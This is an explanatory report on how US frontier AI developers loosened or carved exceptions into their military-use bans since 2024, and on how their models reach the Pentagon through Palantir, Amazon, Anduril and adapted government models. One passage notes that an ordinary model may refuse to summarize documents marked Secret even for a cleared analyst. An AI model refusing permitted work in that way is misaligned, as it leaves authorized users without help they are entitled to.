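# Frontier AI Developers and the US Military: The Turn to National-Security Work since 2024

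## What separated AI companies from the US military before 2024?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. At the end of 2023, several of them still barred the military from some or all uses of their models. Over the next two years, they dropped or narrowed those bans and partnered with defense contractors. In the same period, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). In 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms of use. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

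Before 2024, AI companies kept their distance from the US military partly on principle, but much of the reason was commercial or procedural. The Pentagon was a small and awkward customer, and the way it bought software suited a different kind of supplier.

### Defense money, then distance

Military spending helped build Silicon Valley. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts that companies such as Fairchild Semiconductor made silicon chips under defense contracts from the late 1950s. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded early work on computing and the internet and later supported research that led to self-driving cars and Apple's Siri.

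The usual account of the break starts with a Pentagon dinner in the fall of 1993, later known as "the Last Supper". William Perry, then the deputy secretary of defense, told about two dozen defense executives to plan for a lasting drop in military spending now that the Cold War was over. Mergers followed, and over about two decades an industry of more than 75 firms shrank to five: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. These prime contractors, or "primes", together receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year.

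Shyam Sankar blames that dinner for a "decoupling of commercial innovation from defense". He is the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the military and wants business that has long gone to the prime contractors, so he has a stake in this account. It is also incomplete. Mergers among weapons makers left the Pentagon with fewer suppliers, but they don't explain why the young internet companies had so little interest in becoming new ones.

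Money explains more of the separation. Technology companies in the 1990s and 2000s earned enough from consumers and businesses worldwide to ignore the government. Lauren Dailey, an Army procurement specialist who later worked in Silicon Valley, said in 2021 that the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer" there. The Pentagon also had other priorities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, huge shares of its budget went to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the technology they required, according to Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations.

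Distrust also separated the companies from the military, and in the Bay Area it went back to the Vietnam War. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government had hacked technology companies to spy. A few years later Apple refused the FBI's request to unlock the phone of a gunman who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director who now works for the weapons maker Anduril, has written that Washington took the refusal as evidence that Silicon Valley was "morally unserious".

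Technology companies never fully separated from the military. Palantir, founded in 2003, took about $2 million from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm, and was doing business with national-security agencies by 2008. Even so, it had to sue the government in 2016 to win an Army contract, relying on a Clinton-era law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before building its own.

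In the spring of 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter made the Pentagon's most visible attempt to return, going to Stanford University and promising to "rebuild the bridge between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley". His deputy, Robert Work, had been developing a strategy of using AI and automation to stay ahead of China and Russia, but the Pentagon no longer led the world in either technology. Carter therefore announced the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, an office that would find commercial technology and sign contracts for it in months instead of years. It opened in Mountain View, less than four miles from Google's headquarters.

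After about three years, the Pentagon made the office permanent and dropped "Experimental" from its name. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the office had by then awarded $354 million across 104 contracts, or about $3.4 million each. That is very little money for the Pentagon and not much for Google. The unit now has a budget of nearly $1 billion. Its director, Owen West, is on leave to run Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to put the military's scattered drone programs under a single command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

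### Project Maven and Google's principles

Google's work on military AI ended badly. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 as its first attempt to bring machine learning into intelligence and operations. Google supplied computer vision, software that identifies objects in images and video, so that analysts could get through more drone footage than they could watch themselves. The military first used Maven to monitor the Islamic State.

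Google described the work as non-offensive because the software only flagged images for a person to review. But someone could still use the results to strike a vehicle the software had helped find. In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". Some employees resigned, and in June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract.

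A few days later Pichai published the company's AI Principles, which included a list of four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

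This was narrower than what the protesters had asked for. Pichai wrote in the same announcement that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. A strict reading of the wording could also have allowed Maven itself, because software that sorts drone footage is not obviously a weapon, and its main purpose is not obviously to cause injury.

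Google's principles had some effect on what it sold. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The same month, Microsoft said that it would sell the Pentagon AI and other advanced technology. The industry was divided over military work, and so was Google, where executives who saw an opportunity in defense work disagreed with many of their engineers.

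Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and eventually Anthropic carried on Maven without Google. It is now a permanent program built around Palantir's Maven Smart System. Google removed its exclusion of weapons in 2025.

OpenAI's early usage policy was blunter than Google's principles, listing "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses of its models until January 2024.

### Usage policies and contracts

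A usage policy is a developer's published rules for what customers may do with its models. The developer writes the policy alone, applies it to customers in general and can change it at any time. It can enforce the policy by closing accounts or training models to refuse certain requests. Google's 2018 principles were slightly different because they covered what Google itself would build.

A contract is an agreement with one customer, and normally neither side can change it alone. It can add limits to those in the company's usage policy or make exceptions to them. A company with a strict published policy may therefore have granted an exception to a particular agency. Deleting a ban from the website does not mean that a company has made a sale, and the company may still write the same restriction into a contract.

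A vendor's usage policy can become part of a government contract through its software license. Under long-standing federal purchasing rules, agencies are to buy commercial software under the vendor's ordinary license, as long as the license is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs.

The government can also use contract terms to restrict developers. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A developer that signed such a clause could not enforce its usage policy by switching off the service.

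### How the Pentagon buys software

Ordinary Pentagon purchases follow federal contracting regulations and are slow. Officials first define in detail what the military needs. They then publish a solicitation, companies submit formal proposals, and officials score them against criteria set in advance. The winner may have to provide extensive cost data to show that its price is fair. A losing bidder can file a protest, which can delay the purchase.

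For a young company, the worst part of selling to the military is the wait between a successful prototype and a contract large enough to sustain the business, which people in the industry call the Valley of Death.

The alternative is an Other Transaction agreement, a deal exempt from most of those rules, including the main statutes on competition and on contract disputes. NASA first used such agreements in the 1950s, during the space race. The Defense Innovation Unit combined them with a quick form of solicitation, the Commercial Solutions Opening, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a process that runs roughly like this:

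1. The Pentagon publishes a problem that it wants solved, without a detailed specification of the product.
2. Companies pitch their solutions in white papers, slides and video demonstrations.
3. Officials judge each pitch on its merits, with no formal scoring scheme, and can choose several companies.
4. The Pentagon and each chosen company negotiate an agreement for a prototype. Everything is open to bargaining, including who owns the intellectual property and the data.
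5. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move the company straight to a production agreement. It need not hold another competition, because the first round counts as one.

The method was so attractive because its last step took a successful prototype directly into production. The Pentagon had traditionally used Other Transactions for research and prototypes, which left the gap between prototype and production, known as the Valley of Death, in place. Dailey, the procurement specialist, noticed that a passage of fewer than 150 words in the 2016 defense authorization act allowed the direct move. With software, the two stages can be close together anyway, since a working prototype may already be most of the product.

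The Pentagon made about 1,700 Other Transaction awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when their value reached $18 billion. Follow-on production agreements accounted for about an eighth of the 2024 total, or $2.2 billion, up from $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2021. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made Other Transactions a preferred way of buying software, and the Pentagon used them for that year's awards to AI developers.

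These figures may be unreliable because the Pentagon has had trouble tracking its agreements. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many Other Transactions it had, what they were worth, or which had moved from prototype to production. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in September 2025 that the data were still poor. Congress receives a yearly list of the agreements, but the Pentagon does not publish it, and the agreements do not appear in USAspending, the usual public database for federal contracts. It is also unclear how far a rejected company can challenge an award in court.

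Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Barack Obama and encouraged Other Transactions in some cases, calls them the perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. He also warns that a badly written agreement makes it very hard to hold the contractor to its promises. Other Transactions appeal to AI developers because they are fast and let developers negotiate how the military may use their models, as well as the price. But the negotiations are private, and the public may never learn the terms.

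### Classified networks

A signed agreement alone does not give intelligence analysts access to a model, because much of the military's most sensitive work happens on classified networks, which the government keeps separate from the public internet. The US military has one main network for information classified up to Secret and another for Top Secret.

People normally use a commercial model over the internet, on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. People on a classified network can't do that, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside the network, usually in a data center that a cloud provider has built for classified work. The people who maintain that copy need security clearances.

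The installation then needs its own approval. A government official reviews its security and decides in writing whether to accept the remaining risks, a decision called an authorization to operate. The authorization covers a particular system in a particular setting, so a model that the Pentagon has cleared for unclassified office work is not automatically cleared for a Secret network, where a leak would do more harm and the security requirements are stricter. Major changes to the system can require a new assessment.

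Before 2024, a developer without cleared staff or an accredited place to run its model could not have served users on classified networks, even if its usage policy had allowed it. The missing certifications that Google cited in 2018 were a similar problem. Cloud companies and defense contractors that already had cleared staff and accredited systems were obvious partners. A developer can look for signs on its own servers that customers are breaking its rules, but it may see little or nothing of what they do inside a classified network.

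### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon, like the companies, had rules that restrained military AI. Carter, then deputy secretary, issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023.

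The 2023 version of the directive still seems to be in force, though its replacement is overdue. On June 5, 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. On September 23, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 review procedure as current.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general category such as "any tank of this model".

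Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when force is used. A weapon that picks its own targets can meet this requirement without a person approving each strike, if commanders exercise enough judgment in deciding where, when and how to use it. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for carrying the phrase over from 2012 without clarifying it.

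Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commanders intend or else stop or request an operator's input, and that there are plans for realistic testing. In the second, they require tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, controls that people can understand, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

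Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approvals. Autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against incoming objects such as missiles are also exempt, provided that an operator supervises them and can step in. So are systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

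The Pentagon's directive sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons but bans none of them. At the time of the 2023 release, Breaking Defense quoted a description saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Because the directive is a policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A company that refuses to let its model run fully autonomous weapons is asking for a limit that the directive has never included.

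Machine learning also strains the procedure because a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can require new senior reviews, yet the military has good reason to keep retraining a model on fresh battlefield data. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing one version can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next.

Much of what a language model might do for the military falls outside these reviews. The directive does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that are not weapons, which seems to exclude a model that summarizes intelligence reports. Even within a weapon system, software can find, identify and rank potential targets and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator selects which to engage. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole software-driven kill chain, the sequence of decisions that ends in a strike,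 as a weapon system, which would require the Pentagon to change its definition of an autonomous weapon.

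## Which bans on military use did the companies drop, and what replaced them?

OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, and Google deleted its list of excluded applications in February 2025. Anthropic and Meta kept their prohibitions but made exceptions for chosen government customers. xAI seems never to have had a ban.

When a company deletes a ban, every customer may do what the ban covered, unless another rule forbids it. An exception leaves the ban in place for everyone else, and outsiders may never see the terms that apply to the exempted customer. Google now promises in its principles to weigh benefits against risks, so whether it allows a particular use depends on how it weighs them.

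### OpenAI's deletion

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version dropped the phrase "military and warfare". It prohibited users from using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed it. The deletion was easy to miss because OpenAI had rewritten the whole page. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the January 2024 update only as clearer and more specific to each service. Bai's *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024), an entry in an archive that tracks companies' terms, described the old restrictions as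 absorbed into new "universal" prohibitions. The entry did not mention the military.

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember. Felix declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but wrote that nobody, including the military, could use the models to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. In a later email, Felix cited a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA as an example of work that OpenAI did want. Felix said the goal of the update was "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

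The old phrase was already clear, though, and the new wording did not settle which military work OpenAI could support. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said that a ban on weapons alone could let OpenAI support the military systems around a weapon, such as command and control. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy put legal compliance ahead of safety, even though much weapons development and warfare is legal.

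OpenAI could still close an account for breaking the weapons rule, but it had given up the power to turn away a military customer without asking what the customer wanted the model for. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever used that power. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by January 2024 US military personnel seemed to be using custom ChatGPT bots to speed up their paperwork. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their acceptable use policies.

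OpenAI later restored part of what it had removed. Its *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, 2025, banned the development, procurement or use of weapons, explicitly including conventional weapons. OpenAI also began to prohibit use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", according to a copy of the policy from that month. Agencies therefore needed OpenAI's permission for these uses, which the January 2024 wording had not required.

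### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 15, did not exclude the military by name, but it prohibited people from using the company's Claude models to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". It also prohibited tracking a person's location, behavior or communications without consent, and it barred businesses from using Claude for "battlefield management applications". An army could have used Claude for payroll, but the policy would have ruled out most of an intelligence agency's work. US law-enforcement agencies could use Claude for back-office work and for tasks such as locating missing persons, but the policy made no exception for military or intelligence agencies.

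Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, 2024, made such exceptions possible. Anthropic "may enter into contracts with certain governmental customers that tailor use restrictions" to the customer's mission and legal authority, but only if it first judges that the contract's restrictions and other safeguards are enough to limit the potential harm. The clause does not limit which rules Anthropic may relax.

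Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published in mid-2024, described the first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military activity. The company kept its limits on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 on its own risk scale.

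Anthropic changed its weapons rule in the same period. The 2023 version covered people who "utilize" weapons, while the June 2024 version covered only those who "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" them. Anthropic apparently didn't mean much by the change, since its announcement of the exceptions still listed "the design or use of weapons" among the prohibited activities.

Meta's Llama models are different because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits activities that risk death or bodily harm. The first item it lists is "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to US export rules for military goods. Meta used the same words for Llama 3.

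In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US national-security agencies and the contractors that support them. It left its written ban on military use unchanged, and the ban appears again in the 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Read alone, the ban would still keep those contractors from using Llama for military work.

Later that month, *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reported that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all announced that military work with their models was acceptable. This overstated Anthropic's position, because the exceptions it had announced covered foreign intelligence analysis and left its weapons rule in place.

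A company that grants an exception can still enforce its general rule against everyone else. Anthropic can suspend an account it catches breaking the rule. Meta can object that someone has breached its license, but it can't switch off a copy of Llama on someone else's machine, and researchers linked to the Chinese military built on Llama without its permission. Neither company can make much use of its published policy against an exempted agency, because the agency can point to the permission it has received.

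### Google's balancing test

When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly committed never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes (Hays). The four exclusions it adopted in its 2018 AI Principles and dropped in 2025 were narrower and loosely worded. Fortune (2018) pointed out that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", and that Google had not specified which international norms its surveillance rule referred to.

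On February 4, 2025, Google removed all four exclusions. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that this came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, referred to global competition for AI leadership.

The replacement, Google's *AI Principles*, commits the company to developing and deploying AI where the "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google had used almost the same test since 2018. It originally promised to proceed where it believed the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the risks, and it repeated the idea in the first of the four exclusions, on technologies likely to cause overall harm. But the exclusions for weapons, surveillance and violations of international law made no such allowance for benefits. Google has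 now removed those exclusions, so the cases they covered depend on the balancing test.

Google also weakened its promise on international law. In 2018 it said it would not build technologies whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with those principles, with social responsibility and with "user goals". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called this an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". That is harsh, but it is hard to see what would break the new promise, since a company can carry out due diligence on a project and still approve it. The principles also don't set out which takes priority when a user's goals conflict with human rights.

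Before the change, a Google employee who objected to a weapons project could argue that it broke a rule. Now the employee would have to argue that Google misjudged the benefits and risks, even though Google has most of the relevant information and makes the decision. In both periods Google alone decided whether to follow its principles, so the old exclusions also depended on its willingness to keep them.

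### Whether xAI had a ban

None of xAI's published policies since January 2025 has banned military use. In the policy that took effect on January 2, xAI (2025) prohibited "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" but did not mention conventional weapons. It also told users not to "critically harm" human life or destroy property, and it listed espionage and spying among illegal activities. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) for business customers required them to follow that policy and added no rule about the military. The January 2025 policy replaced an earlier one, so xAI could have banned military use in its first year or two, but there is no sign that it did.

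Taken literally, the rule against critically harming human life would bar an army from using xAI's Grok models to plan an attack. xAI presumably did not read the rule that way, since it signed its Pentagon agreement later in 2025.

### Four tasks under the old and new rules

Suppose that a US military intelligence unit, acting within the law, wants to use a model to summarize intercepted foreign messages, rank targets for a strike, design a conventional munition and monitor people living in the United States. The table shows how the published wording applies to each use, leaving aside any private contract. "Allowed" means that no published rule clearly prohibits the use, and "Unclear" means that the wording supports more than one answer.

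| Policy | Summarize foreign messages | Rank strike targets | Design a munition | Monitor US residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before January 10, 2024 | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| OpenAI, from January 10, 2024 | Allowed | Unclear | Barred | Unclear |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Probably barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Anthropic, mid-2024, selected agencies | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Barred |
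| Meta, general Llama policy | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Meta, exempted US agencies from November 2024 | Probably allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google, 2018 | Unclear | Probably barred | Probably barred | Unclear |
| Google, from February 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI, January 2025 (no earlier ban known) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In the table, OpenAI's early policy and Meta's general policy count as bans on all military use. Both list the military under a heading about physical harm, so a lawyer could have argued that they allowed harmless tasks such as summarizing a message. The more natural reading is that both companies treated military work as harmful in itself.

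Anthropic's 2023 rule against tracking communications without consent applies more clearly to intercepting messages than to summarizing them. But Anthropic later added an exception to permit foreign intelligence analysis, which suggests that the company thought its policy prohibited such work. Under Google's 2018 principles, whether summarizing the messages was allowed depends on whether intercepting them violated "internationally accepted norms", and governments routinely spy on each other.

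OpenAI's 2024 wording is hardest to apply to ranking targets, because the model doesn't fire any weapons and an officer still chooses whom to strike. Felix said that nobody could use the technology to injure others, which suggests a ban, since a ranked list of strike targets has little other purpose. On Suchman's reading, OpenAI could call the same list operational support and allow it. Anthropic's prohibition on battlefield management rules out target ranking more directly.

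The policies are clearest on munition design, because OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their bans on developing weapons. Google's 2018 exclusion would have stopped it from building a tool to design munitions. The exclusion less clearly covered a weapons engineer asking a general-purpose model the same questions, because such a model's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. xAI prohibited only chemical, biological and mass-destruction weapons, which suggests that it allowed conventional ones, but its rule against harming human life suggests otherwise.

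OpenAI and Anthropic set different limits on monitoring US residents. Before October 2025, OpenAI restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Gizmodo noted may not rule out monitoring that the law permits. Anthropic prohibited tracking people without their consent. Because a warrant can authorize surveillance without the person's consent, Anthropic's rule also covered much lawful government monitoring.

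### The published policies in late 2026

Google's balancing test was still in place on September 24, 2026, when ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks* recorded the text. Meta's 2025 Llama policy still contains the old military ban, and its exception for US agencies is outside that clause.

xAI's service now belongs to a SpaceX company called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI (2026) adopted its current policy on August 14, again with no ban on military customers or conventional weapons. But the policy lists espionage under harmful and abusive activity, where xAI's 2025 policy had listed it under illegal activity. That makes it harder to argue that lawful espionage is exempt, so a strict reader might now bar the unit from summarizing intercepted messages. SpaceXSI also prohibits "high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety". This could cover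 an automatic ranking of people to attack, although the rule appears in a list about complying with laws and regulations.

Anthropic has the most detailed weapons rule of the five companies. Its *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, prohibits developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also prohibits putting weapons on drones. The policy's surveillance rule covers the "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies even if someone else intercepted the data. Anthropic therefore prohibits all four tasks by default.

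Yet the policy repeats the 2024 clause on government contracts word for word. Anthropic could permit any of the four tasks by contract if it judged the safeguards adequate, and outsiders could not tell from its published rules that it had done so. Anthropic has also added that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as a whole, so a weapons manufacturer may use Claude for work unrelated to weapons.

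OpenAI began by deleting its ban on military use, but it now has prohibitions with exceptions, much like Anthropic's. Its policy effective November 20, 2026, still bans weapons development and use, and it extends the approval requirement for national security and intelligence work to law enforcement. The policy also allows OpenAI to exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions", which it does not specify. It incorporates principles that OpenAI announced on July 8 in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

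In those principles, OpenAI refuses to support three things:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgment and accountability
- uses that evade the law, oversight or accountability

Offensive military operations are not on the list, and OpenAI writes that targeting is "not categorically disallowed". OpenAI does not require people to approve every action a system takes, as long as they make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use. This standard is close to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, under which commanders can exercise judgment by deciding where and how to use an autonomous weapon.

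The intelligence unit would therefore need OpenAI's approval to summarize foreign messages. It could also request approval to rank strike targets, though OpenAI would examine that request more closely. OpenAI bars designing a munition by default, but weapons design is not among the three uses it refuses outright, so an exception seems possible.

OpenAI has only partly settled whether it will support monitoring US residents. It rules out "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, as well as some specific abuses, such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. That wording might still allow a large program with legal authority and a few constraints. OpenAI expects its decisions on surveillance requests to build up into a kind of "case law", but it promises to share those precedents only within the company.

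## How do the models reach the military, and what are they used for?

The models first reached the military inside other companies' products. Anthropic's Claude got onto classified networks through Palantir's software and Amazon's servers. OpenAI and Meta each partnered with the weapons maker Anduril, and Meta also let more than a dozen contractors build on Llama. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models for unclassified work.

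Companies and officials have been fairly open about the office work and much vaguer about combat.

### From an analyst's question to a decision

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI Platform, which connects language models to a customer's data. Palantir hosted Claude in an environment that the Defense Information Systems Agency had accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to Secret. Amazon Web Services supported that environment, and customers reached the model through its SageMaker service.

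Few companies held that accreditation, and Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that firms experienced in government contracting had a head start.

The companies said Claude would be used for analysis, which meant processing large amounts of data, finding patterns and helping officials review documents. As evidence that the product worked, Palantir's Shyam Sankar cited an insurance company that had cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours, but he didn't cite a military test.

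Suppose an analyst on a Secret network wants a summary of several hundred reports about activity at a foreign port. The request would travel roughly like this:

1. The analyst types the question into AIP.
2. AIP gathers the relevant reports and combines them with the question into a prompt, the text that the model works from.
3. AIP sends the prompt to a copy of Claude on the accredited servers.
4. Claude produces a summary, and AIP displays it.
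5. The analyst checks the summary against the reports and passes it to an officer, who decides what to do about the port.

Anthropic and Palantir promised that Claude would help officials make decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities". This leaves the decision with a person but doesn't require anyone to check Claude's summary before deciding.

The companies did not announce who can see the data or switch off the model. The table lists the most likely answers, based on how classified systems generally work.

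| Step | Who holds the contract | Who sees the data | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir's software | Palantir, with the agency | The analyst, and perhaps cleared Palantir staff | Palantir, by disconnecting Claude, or the agency, by withdrawing its approval |
| Amazon's servers | Amazon, probably with Palantir | Probably nobody at Amazon in normal operation | Amazon, by shutting down the service |
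| Claude | Anthropic, with its two partners | Probably nobody at Anthropic | Anthropic, but perhaps only by ending the partnership or withholding new versions |
| The decision | No company | The officer and the officer's colleagues | The officer, by ignoring the summary |

Anthropic made the model but is the company furthest from the analyst using it. If the analyst broke Anthropic's rules, the company would probably learn of it only from Palantir or the agency.

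The model is also the easiest part to replace. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that the Pentagon had moved all of its Palantir work off Claude "months ago", after its dispute with Anthropic. He also said that the move was about 90% complete across the military's classified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An analyst could presumably have kept using the same Palantir software with a different model behind it.

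### Claude Gov and other adapted models

In April 2025, Palantir announced a second arrangement with Anthropic, this one for less sensitive work. Anthropic would join FedStart, a program that lets other companies run their products inside Palantir's accredited environment. It could then offer its ordinary Claude application at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified military information. Google Cloud was to host the application, although Google sells a competing model. Government staff would use it for writing, analyzing data and solving problems.

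In June 2025 Anthropic introduced versions of Claude adapted for people who work in classified environments (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). It said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. Anthropic had used feedback from government customers to make the models better at handling intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and the languages and dialects that matter to national security.

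Claude Gov also refuses less often when it handles classified material. Models can refuse requests because of their training or the filters around them. An ordinary model may treat a document marked Secret as a leak and decline to summarize it, which is sensible on the public internet but doesn't help an analyst with a clearance.

Anthropic suggested using Claude Gov for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. The exceptions it had announced in mid-2024 covered only foreign intelligence analysis, so the first two uses look like an expansion. Anthropic did not define them, and "operational support" could mean scheduling aircraft maintenance or preparing a raid. In the announcement, Anthropic also said the models had gone through its usual safety testing, but it gave no results and named no agencies.

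Some agencies apparently used Claude without Palantir's software. When Anthropic announced its own Pentagon agreement later in 2025, it described Claude as part of "mission workflows" on classified networks through Palantir, and separately listed Claude Gov as running on AWS infrastructure.

Meta's supply chain is much looser because contractors can download Llama and run it themselves. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists 14 partners, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin and Deloitte, that planned to build Llama into government applications. The uses included logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and tracking terrorists' finances.

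Scale AI, one of Meta's partners, trained Llama 3 further on national-security work and called the result Defense Llama. It can help plan military operations and analyze an adversary's vulnerabilities, uses that are closer to combat than most of those Anthropic and Palantir had described. Requests to the model need not pass through Meta's systems, so Meta may never learn what the planners asked.

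### Anduril's drone defenses and headsets

Both Anduril partnerships concern combat equipment. On December 4, 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced that they would work together on defenses against drones. Anduril's release, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), describes a plan to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's defense systems and its Lattice software. The companies wanted to improve how US and allied forces detect, assess and respond to "potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". They would explore whether the models could quickly interpret urgent information and reduce the workload of human operators.

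"Responding" to a drone can go beyond surveillance to jamming it or shooting it down, but OpenAI and Anduril did not specify whether an OpenAI model would help choose what to shoot at. They also gave no price or delivery date and named no Pentagon contract. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) described the deal as putting OpenAI's technology into a weapons maker's systems, and as OpenAI's most significant push yet into defense.

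When OpenAI partnered with Anduril on defenses against drones, its usage policy prohibited using its service to "develop or use weapons", with no exception for defensive ones. OpenAI must have read this rule narrowly or made an exception for Anduril. Chief executive Sam Altman presented the partnership as a way to protect US military personnel, and a system that shoots down drones does not target people. The Pentagon's own rules are also looser for defensive systems, since Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defenses of bases and vehicles from senior review.

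Palantir brought Claude to the customer's classified data, whereas OpenAI and Anduril planned to train models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations. OpenAI would therefore help build a specialized military system as well as supply a general one.

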